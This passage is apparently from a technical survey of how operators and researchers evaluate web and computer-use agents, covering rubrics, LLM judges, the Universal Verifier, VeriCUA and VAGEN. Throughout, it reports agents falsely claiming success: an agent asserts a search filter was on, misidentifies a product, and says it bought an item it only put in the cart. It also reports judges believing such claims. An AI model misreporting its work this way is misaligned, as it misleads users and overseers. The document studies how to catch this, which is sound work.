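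Process and outcome scores can differ widely. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, Rosset and colleagues' verifier judged that 63.5% of runs by a GPT-5 agent had a good process, but only 39.9% had a successful outcome. Pairs of annotators also agreed less on process than on outcome, reaching a kappa of only 0.45 on process. Operators should therefore use the outcome verdict to decide whether a run needs attention and the process score to find out what went wrong.

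### Failures the agent could and could not have avoided

To mark the agent's process fairly, the evaluator has to know which obstacles were outside the agent's control. According to Rosset and colleagues, such obstacles include CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated visitors), login walls for which the agent has no credentials, discontinued products, sold-out dates and searches with no matching result. Avoidable failures include choosing the wrong item, reasoning badly, claiming success without evidence, skipping a required step and giving up after one attempt.

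The same event can be avoidable in one run and unavoidable in another. A login wall is unavoidable unless the agent had the password in its instructions. A fully booked Thursday is unavoidable unless the agent checked the wrong week. The rubric should therefore record what information and permissions the agent had, and what it was supposed to try before stopping.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the data company Snowflake for debugging agents. It leaves external failures, such as rate limits (caps on how often a program may call a service), out of the evaluation. Separate LLM judges assess whether the agent met the goal and how good its plans and actions were. On 59 test runs, the judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had labelled, while an existing single judge found 154. Some of the separate judges also raised many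 false alarms. Only 37% of the planning errors that one of them flagged were real.

Leaving out external failures makes sense for a developer who wants to improve the agent. An evaluator of live runs should count them, because the clerk still needs the booking moved even if the portal was down. Distinguishing external failures from the agent's own errors is still useful after the verdict, because someone has to supply a missing password, while a wrong date needs correcting and perhaps a change to the agent.

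### When handing over was the right result

Sometimes the agent should not finish the task. A scheduling agent may have permission to move appointments but not to cancel them. If a customer asks to cancel, the correct outcome is that a person takes over and the appointment stays as it was. A rubric that checks only whether the appointment was cancelled would fail the agent for following its rules.

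In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), judges can rate an outcome as a success, a partial success or a failure. They can also decide that the agent "appropriately transferred" the customer to a person, or that the request was "appropriately out of scope", meaning that it could not be resolved and the agent correctly told the customer so.

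The team at Dialpad, a communications company, started with about 350,000 real support transcripts. Models extracted recurring procedures from the transcripts, and automatic filtering and expert review narrowed these to 80 written "skills", each with its steps, tools and limits. The researchers used the skills to build 500 scenarios with simulated customers and tools, then tested 17 models as the agent. A rule-based program checked whether the agent made the required tool calls, whether it recovered from any calls to unavailable tools, and whether the conversation ended properly. Five LLM judges then scored each conversation independently.

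To pass, a conversation had to end in success, an appropriate transfer or an appropriate out-of-scope reply. It also had to score at least 4 out of 5 both for following the procedure and for respecting the limits. It could not pass if the agent claimed to have done something it had not done, or if there was a serious failure in the rule-based check.

GPT-5.4 ranked first with every judge, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% with the strictest to 58.6% with the most lenient, with a mean of 45.0%. It passed the rule-based check in 90.6% of conversations. The gap was wider for Ministral-8B, a small open model, which passed that check in 86.8% of conversations but had a mean pass rate of only 10.8% with the judges. Checking only that an agent called the right tools is evidently a poor substitute for a full definition of success. Pairs of judges agreed on 84.2% of verdicts, with a mean kappa of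 0.52, even though all five used the same rubric.

Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts for comparison, so the study can't show which judge was right. The pass rate also mixes process with outcome, because a conversation fails if the agent followed the procedure badly, even when the customer got the right appointment. The pass rate therefore doesn't measure the share of customers who got what they needed or how often a transfer was the right decision.

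Two of the study's instructions to its judges are useful elsewhere. The first is that if success depended on a fact the agent never had access to, the judge should not mark down how the agent followed the procedure, but should still score completion by the actual result. The second is that announcing a transfer does not count as a false claim of action unless the agent had a transfer tool. Agents in live systems usually have one, and if an agent promises a transfer without calling the tool, the customer waits for a colleague who was never contacted. The evaluator should check that the request reached a person's queue.

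A rubric with a verdict for correct handovers also needs to limit when that verdict applies, for example by listing the requests that justify a handover. Otherwise an agent could pass by handing over everything. Rosset and colleagues apply a similar condition when an agent is about to commit the user to something, such as a purchase. Stopping at that point counts as a success if the agent lacks permission to continue and as a failure if it has permission.

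Rosset and colleagues fail the outcome of a run that met a login wall, while Laskar and colleagues pass a correct transfer, so the two approaches are in some tension. An operator can record the user's goal as unmet and the handover as correct. The run then still goes to someone who can finish the job, but it doesn't count as the agent's mistake.

### Instructions that reasonable users read differently

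Some instructions do not settle what counts as a correct outcome. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an answer about where NeurIPS 2025 is held may leave out the secondary venue in Mexico City, and whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user named Resy. Their working rule is to judge by the user's primary intent. The user mainly wants a table, so OpenTable is acceptable unless the instruction rules it out. This is sensible for a benchmark, which needs a verdict on every run, but a user with a Resy gift voucher would consider the OpenTable booking a failure. An operator who knows that the platform matters should make it a mandatory criterion.

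*AM-Bench* (2026) separates ambiguous instructions, which have several reasonable readings, from incomplete ones, which omit a key requirement. If Ms Okafor has two bookings, "move her booking to Thursday" is ambiguous, while "move her booking" is incomplete because it omits the new day. The benchmark includes a fully specified version of each task, which is used to judge the agent's work. An evaluator of live runs has no such version, so it may have to interpret the same unclear instruction that the agent received.

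Rosset and colleagues count it as a success when an agent asks the user for missing information, and as a failure when it makes an assumption that does not match the user's intent. An agent that guesses correctly therefore passes. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on requests that depend on first-person images, checks for such guesses. Its reviewers took 78 runs that had reached the right end state and labeled each by whether, when the agent chose an item, it had received a clarifying answer, the evidence had settled the choice, or at least two plausible items remained. A fourth label covered runs where the recording did not show which was true.

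An evaluator of live runs can use the same test without knowing the intended answer. It can judge the run normally if the user's reply or the evidence settled the choice, or if every plausible reading leads to the same result. If the agent chose between Ms Okafor's two bookings without asking, the evaluator should abstain and show both bookings to the clerk, even if the change was made correctly.

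When an instruction often produces runs with doubtful outcomes, its wording may be the problem. Operators can test this by comparing runs on the original wording with runs on a clarified version, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does with three runs of each. If the clarified wording works better, adding a booking number field to the clerk's request form may help more than changing the agent.

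## Judging a run from its recording

An evaluator needs evidence to apply a rubric, and the recording is usually the easiest evidence to get. It exists as soon as the agent stops, and the evaluator can read it without logging in to anything. But a long run can leave more than a hundred screenshots, and evaluators differ mainly in which parts of the recording they read.

### What each evaluator reads

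A coded check uses the least of the recording. It tests only a few fixed points, such as whether the agent called the right tool, ended at the right address or gave the expected answer. It costs almost nothing to run.

Pan and colleagues' 2024 evaluator reads the list of actions and the last screen. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) still uses this design, judging task success from the full action history and the final web page. The design works when the last page shows the result, but less well when the decisive evidence appeared earlier, for example on a filter page that the agent left twenty steps before the end.

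Three other evaluators read more than one screenshot. Rosset and colleagues compare what they read:

| Evaluator | Actions | Screenshots | Final message |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | No | All, or the last 30 of a longer run | Yes |
| WebJudge | All | Those most relevant to the task | No |
| Universal Verifier | All | Those most relevant to each criterion | Yes |

WebVoyager's judge isn't given the list of actions, so in the booking example it would have no record showing that the agent never clicked Save, whereas WebJudge would. WebJudge extracts the key points of the task, scores every screenshot for relevance, and decides from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. It leaves out the agent's final message because the agent may have made it up. According to Rosset and colleagues, WebJudge agreed with human verdicts in 85.7% of cases, compared with 78.7% for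 WebVoyager's judge in the same setting. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) adopted WebJudge's framework after comparing it with a voting judge that agreed with human experts on 76.6% of runs.

A judge that doesn't read the agent's final message can miss a failure when that message is what the user wanted. In one of Rosset and colleagues' runs, the agent opened the right page and extracted the names of some Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, but never passed them on to the user. Such a judge could easily pass that run.

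### Coded rules and early judges on 1,302 runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the main baseline from before the Universal Verifier. It contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks range from online shopping to office work in ServiceNow, a platform for IT and personnel departments. Six experts on web agents read the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and labelled whether each run succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether the agent repeated itself without making progress. A second expert relabelled one group of runs and agreed with the first label on success in 89.3% of cases.

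The team then tested 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own coded rules against the labels, on the 1,106 runs not set aside for development. Two of the judges were versions of Pan and colleagues' evaluator. A third, NNetNav, read text summaries of how the page changed at each step. The other nine were versions of a simple judge that read the agent's actions, its reasoning and the last page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements).

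| Evaluator | Precision of passes | Recall of good runs | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | about 4% | 44.1% |
| Simple judge, GPT-4o, last page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% | about 13% | 16.9% |
| Pan and colleagues' evaluator, last screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | about 12% | 28.5% |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | about 27% | 17.6% |

The paper reports precision and recall. The last two columns are calculated from these and the share of test runs that succeeded, about 27%.

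No judge reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. Lù and colleagues concluded that the judges were not yet reliable enough for automatic evaluation. But precision was low partly because the agents failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks, which left many failed runs that a judge could pass by mistake. If the GPT-4o judge passed failed runs and rejected successful ones at the same rates, its precision would be about 96% on an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

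The coded rules had the opposite weakness. They passed few failed runs but rejected 44% of the good ones, often over differences no user would care about. In one run, an agent was asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine and replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The rule failed the run because it required the name alone. Such errors can also change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the rules gave Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than GPT-4o (29.5% against 25.6%), while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

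The rules did much better on narrow tasks in a known application. On WorkArena, a set of basic ServiceNow tasks, they passed 91.9% of the good runs and no bad ones. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, they passed only 12.5% of the good runs, though very few of the runs there were good. A coded check is therefore a sensible first choice for a task like changing a booking, which has the same form every day. The operator should still review a sample of the runs it rejects. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) offers four useful categories for them: the agent failed, the check was wrong, the task was broken, or the evidence is inconclusive.

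The judges' errors came largely from trusting what the agent wrote. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then stated in its reasoning that the filter was on. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. A third agent was asked to buy cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

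One comparison suggests that the judges relied little on the screen. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the last screenshot, its precision was 64.5%, compared with 60.7% without any view of the last page. Adding the text outline to the screenshot lowered precision to 62.1%.

### The Universal Verifier's ten steps

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier to find small pieces of visual evidence in long runs and to check the agent's claims against them. It works in ten steps:

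1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion.
3. Ordinary code picks the highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion.
4. A model examines those screenshots and notes what each one shows about the criterion.
5. The verifier uses the notes to decide which conditional criteria apply, for example whether Thursday was full.
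6. It compares the rubric's assumptions with what the screens show, and corrects its reading of the criteria where the two differ. It also keeps a score based on the agent's actions alone.
7. It scores the whole rubric again, this time with the screenshots.
8. It searches for side effects that no criterion covers, and settles the process score.
9. It gives the outcome verdict.
10. It locates each failure in the run and assigns it to one of 24 types, such as an invented fact or an unauthorised substitution.

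The operator can run steps 7 to 9 several times in parallel. The verifier then takes the median process score and decides the outcome by majority vote.

#### Scoring every screenshot against every criterion

Rosset and colleagues describe their handling of screenshots as their main contribution. A judge that receives every screenshot at once has to find one decisive image among dozens, but if it receives only the last few, that image may be missing. WebJudge avoids both problems by selecting screenshots. However, it ranks them for the whole task, so it can pick several images of one requirement and leave out the only image of another.

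The Universal Verifier instead scores every screenshot from 0 to 10 on each criterion. In one example, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. A screenshot from the magazine stage scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, while the last screenshot scored the reverse. Each criterion then gets its own small set of images. In Ms Okafor's case, the one screen that shows the note about step-free access would reach the model that checks the note, even if forty other screens showed the calendar.

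Two rules favour recent evidence. If a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the code can drop earlier screenshots that score below 5. If two screenshots have the same score, the later one takes precedence because it is more likely to show the current state.

The closer reading catches errors in runs that look correct. One agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted by price, and a human annotator was inclined to trust the result. The verifier detected that the filtered list still showed a cheaper car than the one the agent chose.

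#### Letting the screen override the agent

The verifier scores the run against the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions, and then with the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues separate the two passes because a model given everything at once may use a screenshot to support a claim the agent made without any basis. A difference between the passes marks a claim for closer inspection. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshot.

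Three kinds of claim count against the agent:

- The screen contradicts it. An agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, when the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.
- Nothing supports it, such as a price that appears in no screenshot.
- The agent did not look at enough to make it. One agent named the highest-ranked hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions.

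A claim that something does not exist can still pass. If none of the pages shows a way to book online, the agent may report that there is none.

The second rule reverses WebVoyager's instruction to believe the agent's answer when the screenshots neither confirm nor contradict it. This explains some of the false alarms, because an agent can be right about something that no screenshot captured.

#### Searching separately for side effects

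If the verifier finds a side effect in its separate pass, the agent loses only part of its process score, depending on how serious the side effect is, but the run nearly always fails on outcome.

There is little published evidence on how well this pass works. Rosset and colleagues drew their labelled runs from benchmarks on which the verifier found about one side effect per hundred runs by the same agent. At that rate, their two labelled sets would contain perhaps two cases in total. The passes for ordinary errors have far more evidence behind them, and the judges in *AgentRewardBench* did much worse at judging side effects than at judging success.

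#### What it costs to run and build

All this takes many more model calls than a single-call judge. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls without majority voting. Of these, 47 scored one screenshot each and can run in parallel on a smaller model.

The verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which an expert refined over three weeks and 32 experiments. An AI research agent that started with the code and blank prompts reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day, but Rosset and colleagues found that it adjusted details and missed the structural ideas behind the expert's largest gains. Since they have released the verifier, an operator would do better to start from their prompts than from scratch.

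### Agreement with human labels

Rosset and colleagues tested the evaluators on 140 labelled runs from WebTailBench and 106 from Online-Mind2Web, another set of tasks on live websites. They ran the older judges first on the models those judges normally use and then on GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier. Each cell gives the WebTailBench result first, then the Online-Mind2Web result.

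| Evaluator and model | Missed failures | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

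GPT-5.2 made WebJudge stricter, as it had WebVoyager's judge, and WebJudge's kappa on the first set fell. When all three evaluators used the same model, the Universal Verifier still agreed best with the human labels, and about as well as the second set's annotators agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues therefore attribute its advantage to its design rather than the model.

Their tests with weaker models support the same conclusion. On the first set, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge, and 0.59 with o4-mini, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. But with GPT-4o it still passed 36% of the failed runs. The design improved overall agreement on every model in the comparison, but getting the very low rate of missed failures also required a strong model. These tests changed the model and kept the verifier's steps the same, so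 it is unclear which parts of the design matter most.

The choice of model changes the balance of errors even when kappa stays the same. In a separate test on the first set, the verifier had a kappa of 0.68 whether it ran on GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.1 it passed 17% of the failed runs and flagged 15% of the good ones. With GPT-5.2 it passed none of the failed runs and flagged 28% of the good ones.

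#### How far to trust these results

The same team built the verifier and the test set, and several details of the tests probably favour the verifier. The first set was also the development set, so the team tuned the prompts on the runs it reports. The in-house annotators who labelled that set used the same definitions of success as the verifier's prompts. Browserbase, which managed the annotators for the second set, employs one of the paper's five authors. Those annotators saw the verifier's verdict before giving the labels used in the table. Their earlier, blind labels produced a kappa of only 0.39.

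Both sets of runs are also small. The reported rates imply that the first set contained about 59 failed runs. Even if the verifier had caught all of them, its true rate of missed failures could be as high as 5%. The second set contained only about 17 good runs, so one run moves the false-alarm rate by six points. On that set, the Universal Verifier and WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 differ by only two or three false alarms.

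Every run in both sets came from Fara-7B, a small computer-use model from Microsoft, so the error rates may not carry over to stronger agents. The verifier passed 71.0% of a GPT-5 agent's runs on about 590 WebVoyager tasks. With a false-alarm rate of 31%, it could have passed at most 69%, even if every run had been good, so its false-alarm rate on these runs must have been lower. That is encouraging for operators with capable agents, but nobody has labelled those runs by hand, so the rate of missed failures is unknown.

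WebVoyager's own judge passed 90.6% of the same runs. The gap was wider for Fara-7B, with WebVoyager's judge passing 74.6% of runs and the Universal Verifier passing 37.9%. Some of the gap comes from the Universal Verifier failing runs that had succeeded. If its error rates from the two labelled sets held here, Fara-7B's true success rate would be around 50% to 55%.

No independent replication of the Universal Verifier's results seems to have appeared so far.

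#### The dispute over AgentRewardBench's labels

Rosset and colleagues also question the labels in the older benchmark, AgentRewardBench. One of their experts reviewed 30 randomly chosen runs that the benchmark counts as successes and that the agent had finished within its step limit. The expert considered eight of them failures. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a phone screenshot of a mattress listing.

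If the objection is right, some of the passes counted as correct for the older judges were missed failures, and the judges did worse than the published figures suggest. But a single reviewer from a competing project judged the sample by that project's guidelines, and the sample of 30 runs leaves a wide margin of error (from about 12% to 46% of the successes). The mattress example looks like a clear labelling error. In other cases, the two teams may have disagreed about when a small flaw counts as a failure.

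### Later tests with newer judges

Newer models have passed the 70% precision ceiling on AgentRewardBench, but with lower recall. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), current judges that write out their verdicts reach 77% to 89% precision but recognise only 35% to 65% of the good runs. Rosset and colleagues saw the same shift when they moved the older judges to GPT-5.2. The paper also tests "decision models", which produce a score that the operator turns into a verdict by choosing a threshold. One of them, pplx-decider 1.2, had 77.4% precision and 70.7% recall. By changing the threshold, an operator can make the evaluator stricter for payments and more lenient for drafts without rewriting its prompt.

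Newer judges are lenient on some tests, though. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs from the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges tended to accept runs in which the agent had failed but declared success, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screen. On 284 hard runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

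The two results are compatible if an evaluator's strictness depends on the runs it judges as well as on its model. Most agents in AgentRewardBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and their failures may be easier for a current model to recognise. Sun and colleagues chose their hard cases because even careful people interpret them differently.

They also found that the most accurate judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training an agent requires. They trained two smaller open judges that are nearly as accurate at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. An operator who checks only a few hundred runs a day would probably do better with one of the expensive judges.

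When a run is long, the evaluator can either receive the whole recording or search it. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on recordings of people working in desktop applications, with a median length of 121 steps. For each task, annotators wrote two similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. The researchers then swapped the instructions, so each recording showed competent work on a slightly different task and counted as a failure. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it as requested.

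On the 528 harder items, GPT-5.5 did much better when it could use tools to choose which screenshots to open. With the tools, it passed 10% of the failures and rejected 28% of the good recordings, compared with 19% and 44% when it received the recording in a single call. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost nothing overall from the tools, and Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, did worse with them. Letting a model choose screenshots therefore seems to help only when it chooses well. The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot instead, which may be the better choice for an operator with a weaker or cheaper model.

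Unlike an agent's runs, these recordings contain no stated reasoning that could mislead the judge, so the results don't measure how well the judges resist a false claim of success. The items are harder than ordinary work because the researchers selected those that three other models often got wrong. On the easier items, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6% across good and failed recordings.

Other tests give more favourable figures, but these depend on how the tests were designed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges got between 9% and 24% of phone runs wrong. In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to filter desktop runs for training data. People who checked 100 of the filtered runs without seeing the model's verdict agreed with it on 87. But the sample apparently contained only runs that the filter had passed, so it could not show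 how many good runs the filter had rejected. The system also wrote each task description after the run, from a summary of what the agent had done, which made the run more likely to match the description. An operator's evaluator has to judge a run against an instruction the user wrote beforehand.

Even an evaluator that reads recordings perfectly can judge only what the operator kept. Suppose an agent tries to move a booking from Tuesday and presses Save, but the portal rejects the change a second after the last screenshot. The actions, screenshots and final message would all be consistent, even though the booking had not moved.

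## Inspecting the system the agent left behind

An evaluator that logged in to the portal would find the booking still on Tuesday, whatever date the form in the screenshots showed. Messages from tools can mislead too. Suppose a booking tool moves Ms Okafor to Thursday but drops the note about step-free access because it is too long for the field. The tool may still return "success", meaning only that it accepted the request. The run would have failed, even though the recording contained the right action, a success message and an honest final report.

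*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers training computer-use agents on large numbers of runs, uses a PDF export to show what each piece of evidence can establish. The recorded command shows that the agent attempted the export, and checking the folder shows that a file exists. To find out whether the file is correct, an evaluator agent opens it and compares its contents with the source workbook. The evaluator starts after the agent stops and works in the agent's original workspace, using the screen, a browser and read-only commands.

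*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) tests how much such access helps by having the same models judge the same runs with and without it. It covers 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, Postgres databases and office software. For all but the web research, it replays the recorded actions to rebuild the state the agent left. With access, GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 59 to 72, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64 to 77. The gains were largest for PowerPoint (31 and 25 points) and smallest for databases (2 and 6), perhaps because a recording of database work already contains the query results as text.

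Allowing more rounds of inspection also helped, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Live access didn't make up for a weaker model, though. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without live access, more than GPT-5 mini scored with it.

### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

*VeriCUA*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong, sets out rules for turning inspections into a verdict. On a live system it works in five steps:

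1. Inspect the context. The evaluator looks at which applications are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised.
2. Write the requirements, using the instruction and what the inspection found.
3. Choose the checks. For each mandatory requirement, a model writes two checks that look in different places where possible. A check is a short list of permitted reads, such as a screenshot or a database query, and a test to apply to the results. Ordinary code applies exact tests, and a separate model call handles questions of meaning.
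4. Mark each requirement as met, unmet or unknown.
5. Combine the marks by fixed rules. The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the evaluator abstains.

Each finding the model proposes must cite a check, and the software around the model rejects the finding if that check never ran. The software also labels every piece of evidence by source. Observations of the system, such as a file or a fresh screenshot, are "attested", while the agent's reasoning, list of actions and final message are "asserted". Asserted evidence alone is never enough to mark a requirement as met.

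This rule exists because the evaluator is testing whether the agent's account is true. An agent that wrongly concludes it pressed Save will repeat that mistake in both its reasoning and its final message. The account is still useful for deciding where to look, for example if the agent names the folder where it saved a file.

A second label separates stored data from what is only on the screen. One attested reading of stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met, but marking it as unmet takes two separate negative checks. The second check makes sense because an evaluator that fails to find a record may have looked in the wrong place.

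Suppose a user asks for a note with the text "Bay 14" in a phone's notes app, and the agent reports that it has saved one. The evaluator might collect this evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | Does it confirm that the app saved the note? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it saved the note | Where to look | No |
| The current screen, with the text in the editor | The text is visible | No, an unsaved edit looks the same |
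| A search of one folder that finds nothing | Weak evidence against | No, the note may be elsewhere |
| An entry in the app's database with the exact text | The app stored the note | Yes |

If the database contains the entry, the requirement is met. If it doesn't, and a second check of the app's stored notes also finds nothing, the requirement is unmet. If the evaluator can't open the database and can see only the screen, the requirement stays unknown and the evaluator abstains.

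### Results on phones, desktops and scientific software

The researchers tested VeriCUA on three benchmarks: AndroidWorld (phone apps), OSWorld (desktop applications) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). They compared it with a model judge and with a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once with full access to the device. All three evaluators and the agents they judged ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

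| Benchmark | Evaluator | Missed failures | Good runs passed | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Model judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 100% | 78.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 84.8% | 100% | 82.4% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | Model judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 100% | 73.4% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 78.1% | 100% | 75.9% |
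| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | Model judge | 24.8% | 60.0% | 100% | 71.6% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 76.9% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA missed the fewest failures on every benchmark and rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of completion. The generated scripts rarely rejected such claims on ScienceBoard. The model wrote the scripts without first inspecting the application, so they could query the wrong locations. VeriCUA also correctly passed an AndroidWorld run that both other evaluators failed. The agent had to build a playback queue in a given order, and VeriCUA confirmed the order by reading the queue from the app's database.

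The model judge was a weak baseline for comparison because it saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. Rosset and colleagues' verifier, which reads the whole recording, would have been a much harder test. The AndroidWorld result also rests on few runs. The counts in the paper imply 74 runs, of which 41 had failed, and VeriCUA wrongly passed three of those 41. With so few failures to check, its true rate of missed failures could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

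VeriCUA also had better access than most operators will have. On AndroidWorld, it could read every database the benchmark's own checker could. When the researchers limited it to the screen, it missed the same number of failures but reached a verdict on only 45% of the runs and passed only 57.6% of the successful ones. An operator whose agent works in another company's portal has no access to the database behind it and can expect more abstentions, unless the evaluator can open other pages in the portal to find what it needs.

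### What abstention buys and costs

In the table, every abstention counts as a failure verdict when the researchers calculate missed failures and good runs passed. An abstention therefore can't be a missed failure, which lowers that rate. Separating the abstentions gives a clearer picture. For OSWorld, the published rates imply roughly these counts:

| VeriCUA's verdict | Good runs | Failed runs | Total |
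|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 114 | 28 | 142 |
| Fail | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| Abstain | 42 | 37 | 79 |
| Total | 160 | 201 | 361 |

Because the evaluator can abstain, about 97% of its failure verdicts were correct, so a person who receives one can start on the repair. But it gave no verdict on 79 runs, which were good about as often as they were bad. An operator who accepted all of them would pass 65 of the 201 failed runs (32%), more than the model judge passed. Treating them all as failures would reject 42 good runs. Either a person has to check them or the evaluator has to gather more evidence.

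Additional evidence helps most when it is of a different kind from what the evaluator already has. VeriCUA evaluated a set of AndroidWorld runs three times with its usual checks and once with checks of screenshots and image files. If two passes reached opposite verdicts, the combined verdict was an abstention. Together the four passes decided 87% of the runs and were right on 96% of those. Adding the visual pass helped more than repeating the usual checks again.

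### When the benchmark's checker is wrong

The true outcomes in these tests came from the benchmarks' own checkers. These are scripts, and they can reject good runs, as the coded rules in *AgentRewardBench* did. According to the VeriCUA paper, about 18 of the 28 apparent missed failures on OSWorld were good runs that the checker had rejected. If so, the real rate of missed failures was nearer 5% than 14%, but another model apparently made that judgement. In a related audit of recorded runs, a model that was not shown either verdict agreed with VeriCUA in 51 of its 81 disagreements with the benchmark, agreed with the benchmark in 20 and gave no clear verdict on the other 10.

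In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (February 2026), Cui, Huang and colleagues used human review to get better evidence while testing a verifier called VAGEN on a corrected edition of OSWorld. They first checked every run the scripts had passed and found no errors. Two researchers then reviewed the runs the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 of them, about a fifth, had succeeded. One task was to change the browser's language to Korean, and the script rejected an agent that did this with commands instead of the settings menu.

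On runs by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, VAGEN agreed with the scripts 83.1% of the time and with the human labels 92.9% of the time. Based on the published precision and recall, it missed about 31% of the runs that the scripts labeled as failures and about 12% of those that humans did. A judge that ran on the same model but read only recordings agreed with the human labels 84.7% of the time.

VAGEN starts with evidence that takes little effort to check: the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. A model has already removed the agent's plans and intentions from the summary. If this evidence doesn't settle the outcome, VAGEN opens earlier screenshots. It inspects the live system last, using commands, Python code or the mouse and keyboard.

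In one run, a user wanted Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode switched on. The agent clicked the switch, the menu closed, and the agent reported success. No screenshot showed the switch after the click, so VAGEN looked at the desktop and saw a notification that should not have appeared with the mode on. After opening the wrong menu, it found the right one and saw that the switch was still off. It then confirmed the failure with several commands.

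VAGEN always gives a verdict, with low, medium or high confidence, while VeriCUA may abstain. VAGEN can also stop as soon as the screenshots look convincing. For the unsaved booking, its first stage would find Thursday in the form and might pass the run without opening the portal. VeriCUA requires stored evidence, which is safer for any task that is supposed to leave a lasting change.

The two systems also gained from different tools. VeriCUA reached a verdict on far more runs when it could read stored data. VAGEN's accuracy fell to 79.4% when it could not operate the screen, but only to 82.0% without commands and Python. This is probably because VAGEN can click through menus and pages, while VeriCUA can only look at what is already on the screen. VAGEN's approach is more practical for a browser agent working in somebody else's portal, but it requires more care with permissions.

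### Keeping the inspection from changing the evidence

A wrong click in a desktop menu does no harm, but in a portal it could submit a form. Even looking can change the system. Opening an email marks it as read, and reloading a page can discard an unsaved edit that explains what went wrong.

Some test systems deliberately change the state the agent left behind. In applications where saving matters, *OpenComputer* tries to save the agent's work after the agent stops and before its checks run. This is reasonable for testing whether the edits are right, but it could hide a failure in a live run. If the agent changed a booking to Thursday without saving it, the evaluator would save the change itself, report that the booking was on Thursday, and miss the agent's mistake.

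Cui and colleagues tried to keep VAGEN from changing anything by telling it only to read and having a second model enforce the rule. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the restriction, which suggests that the verifier rarely altered important evidence. But even a rare change to a customer's records is unacceptable, and Cui and colleagues recommend a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) with limited permissions.

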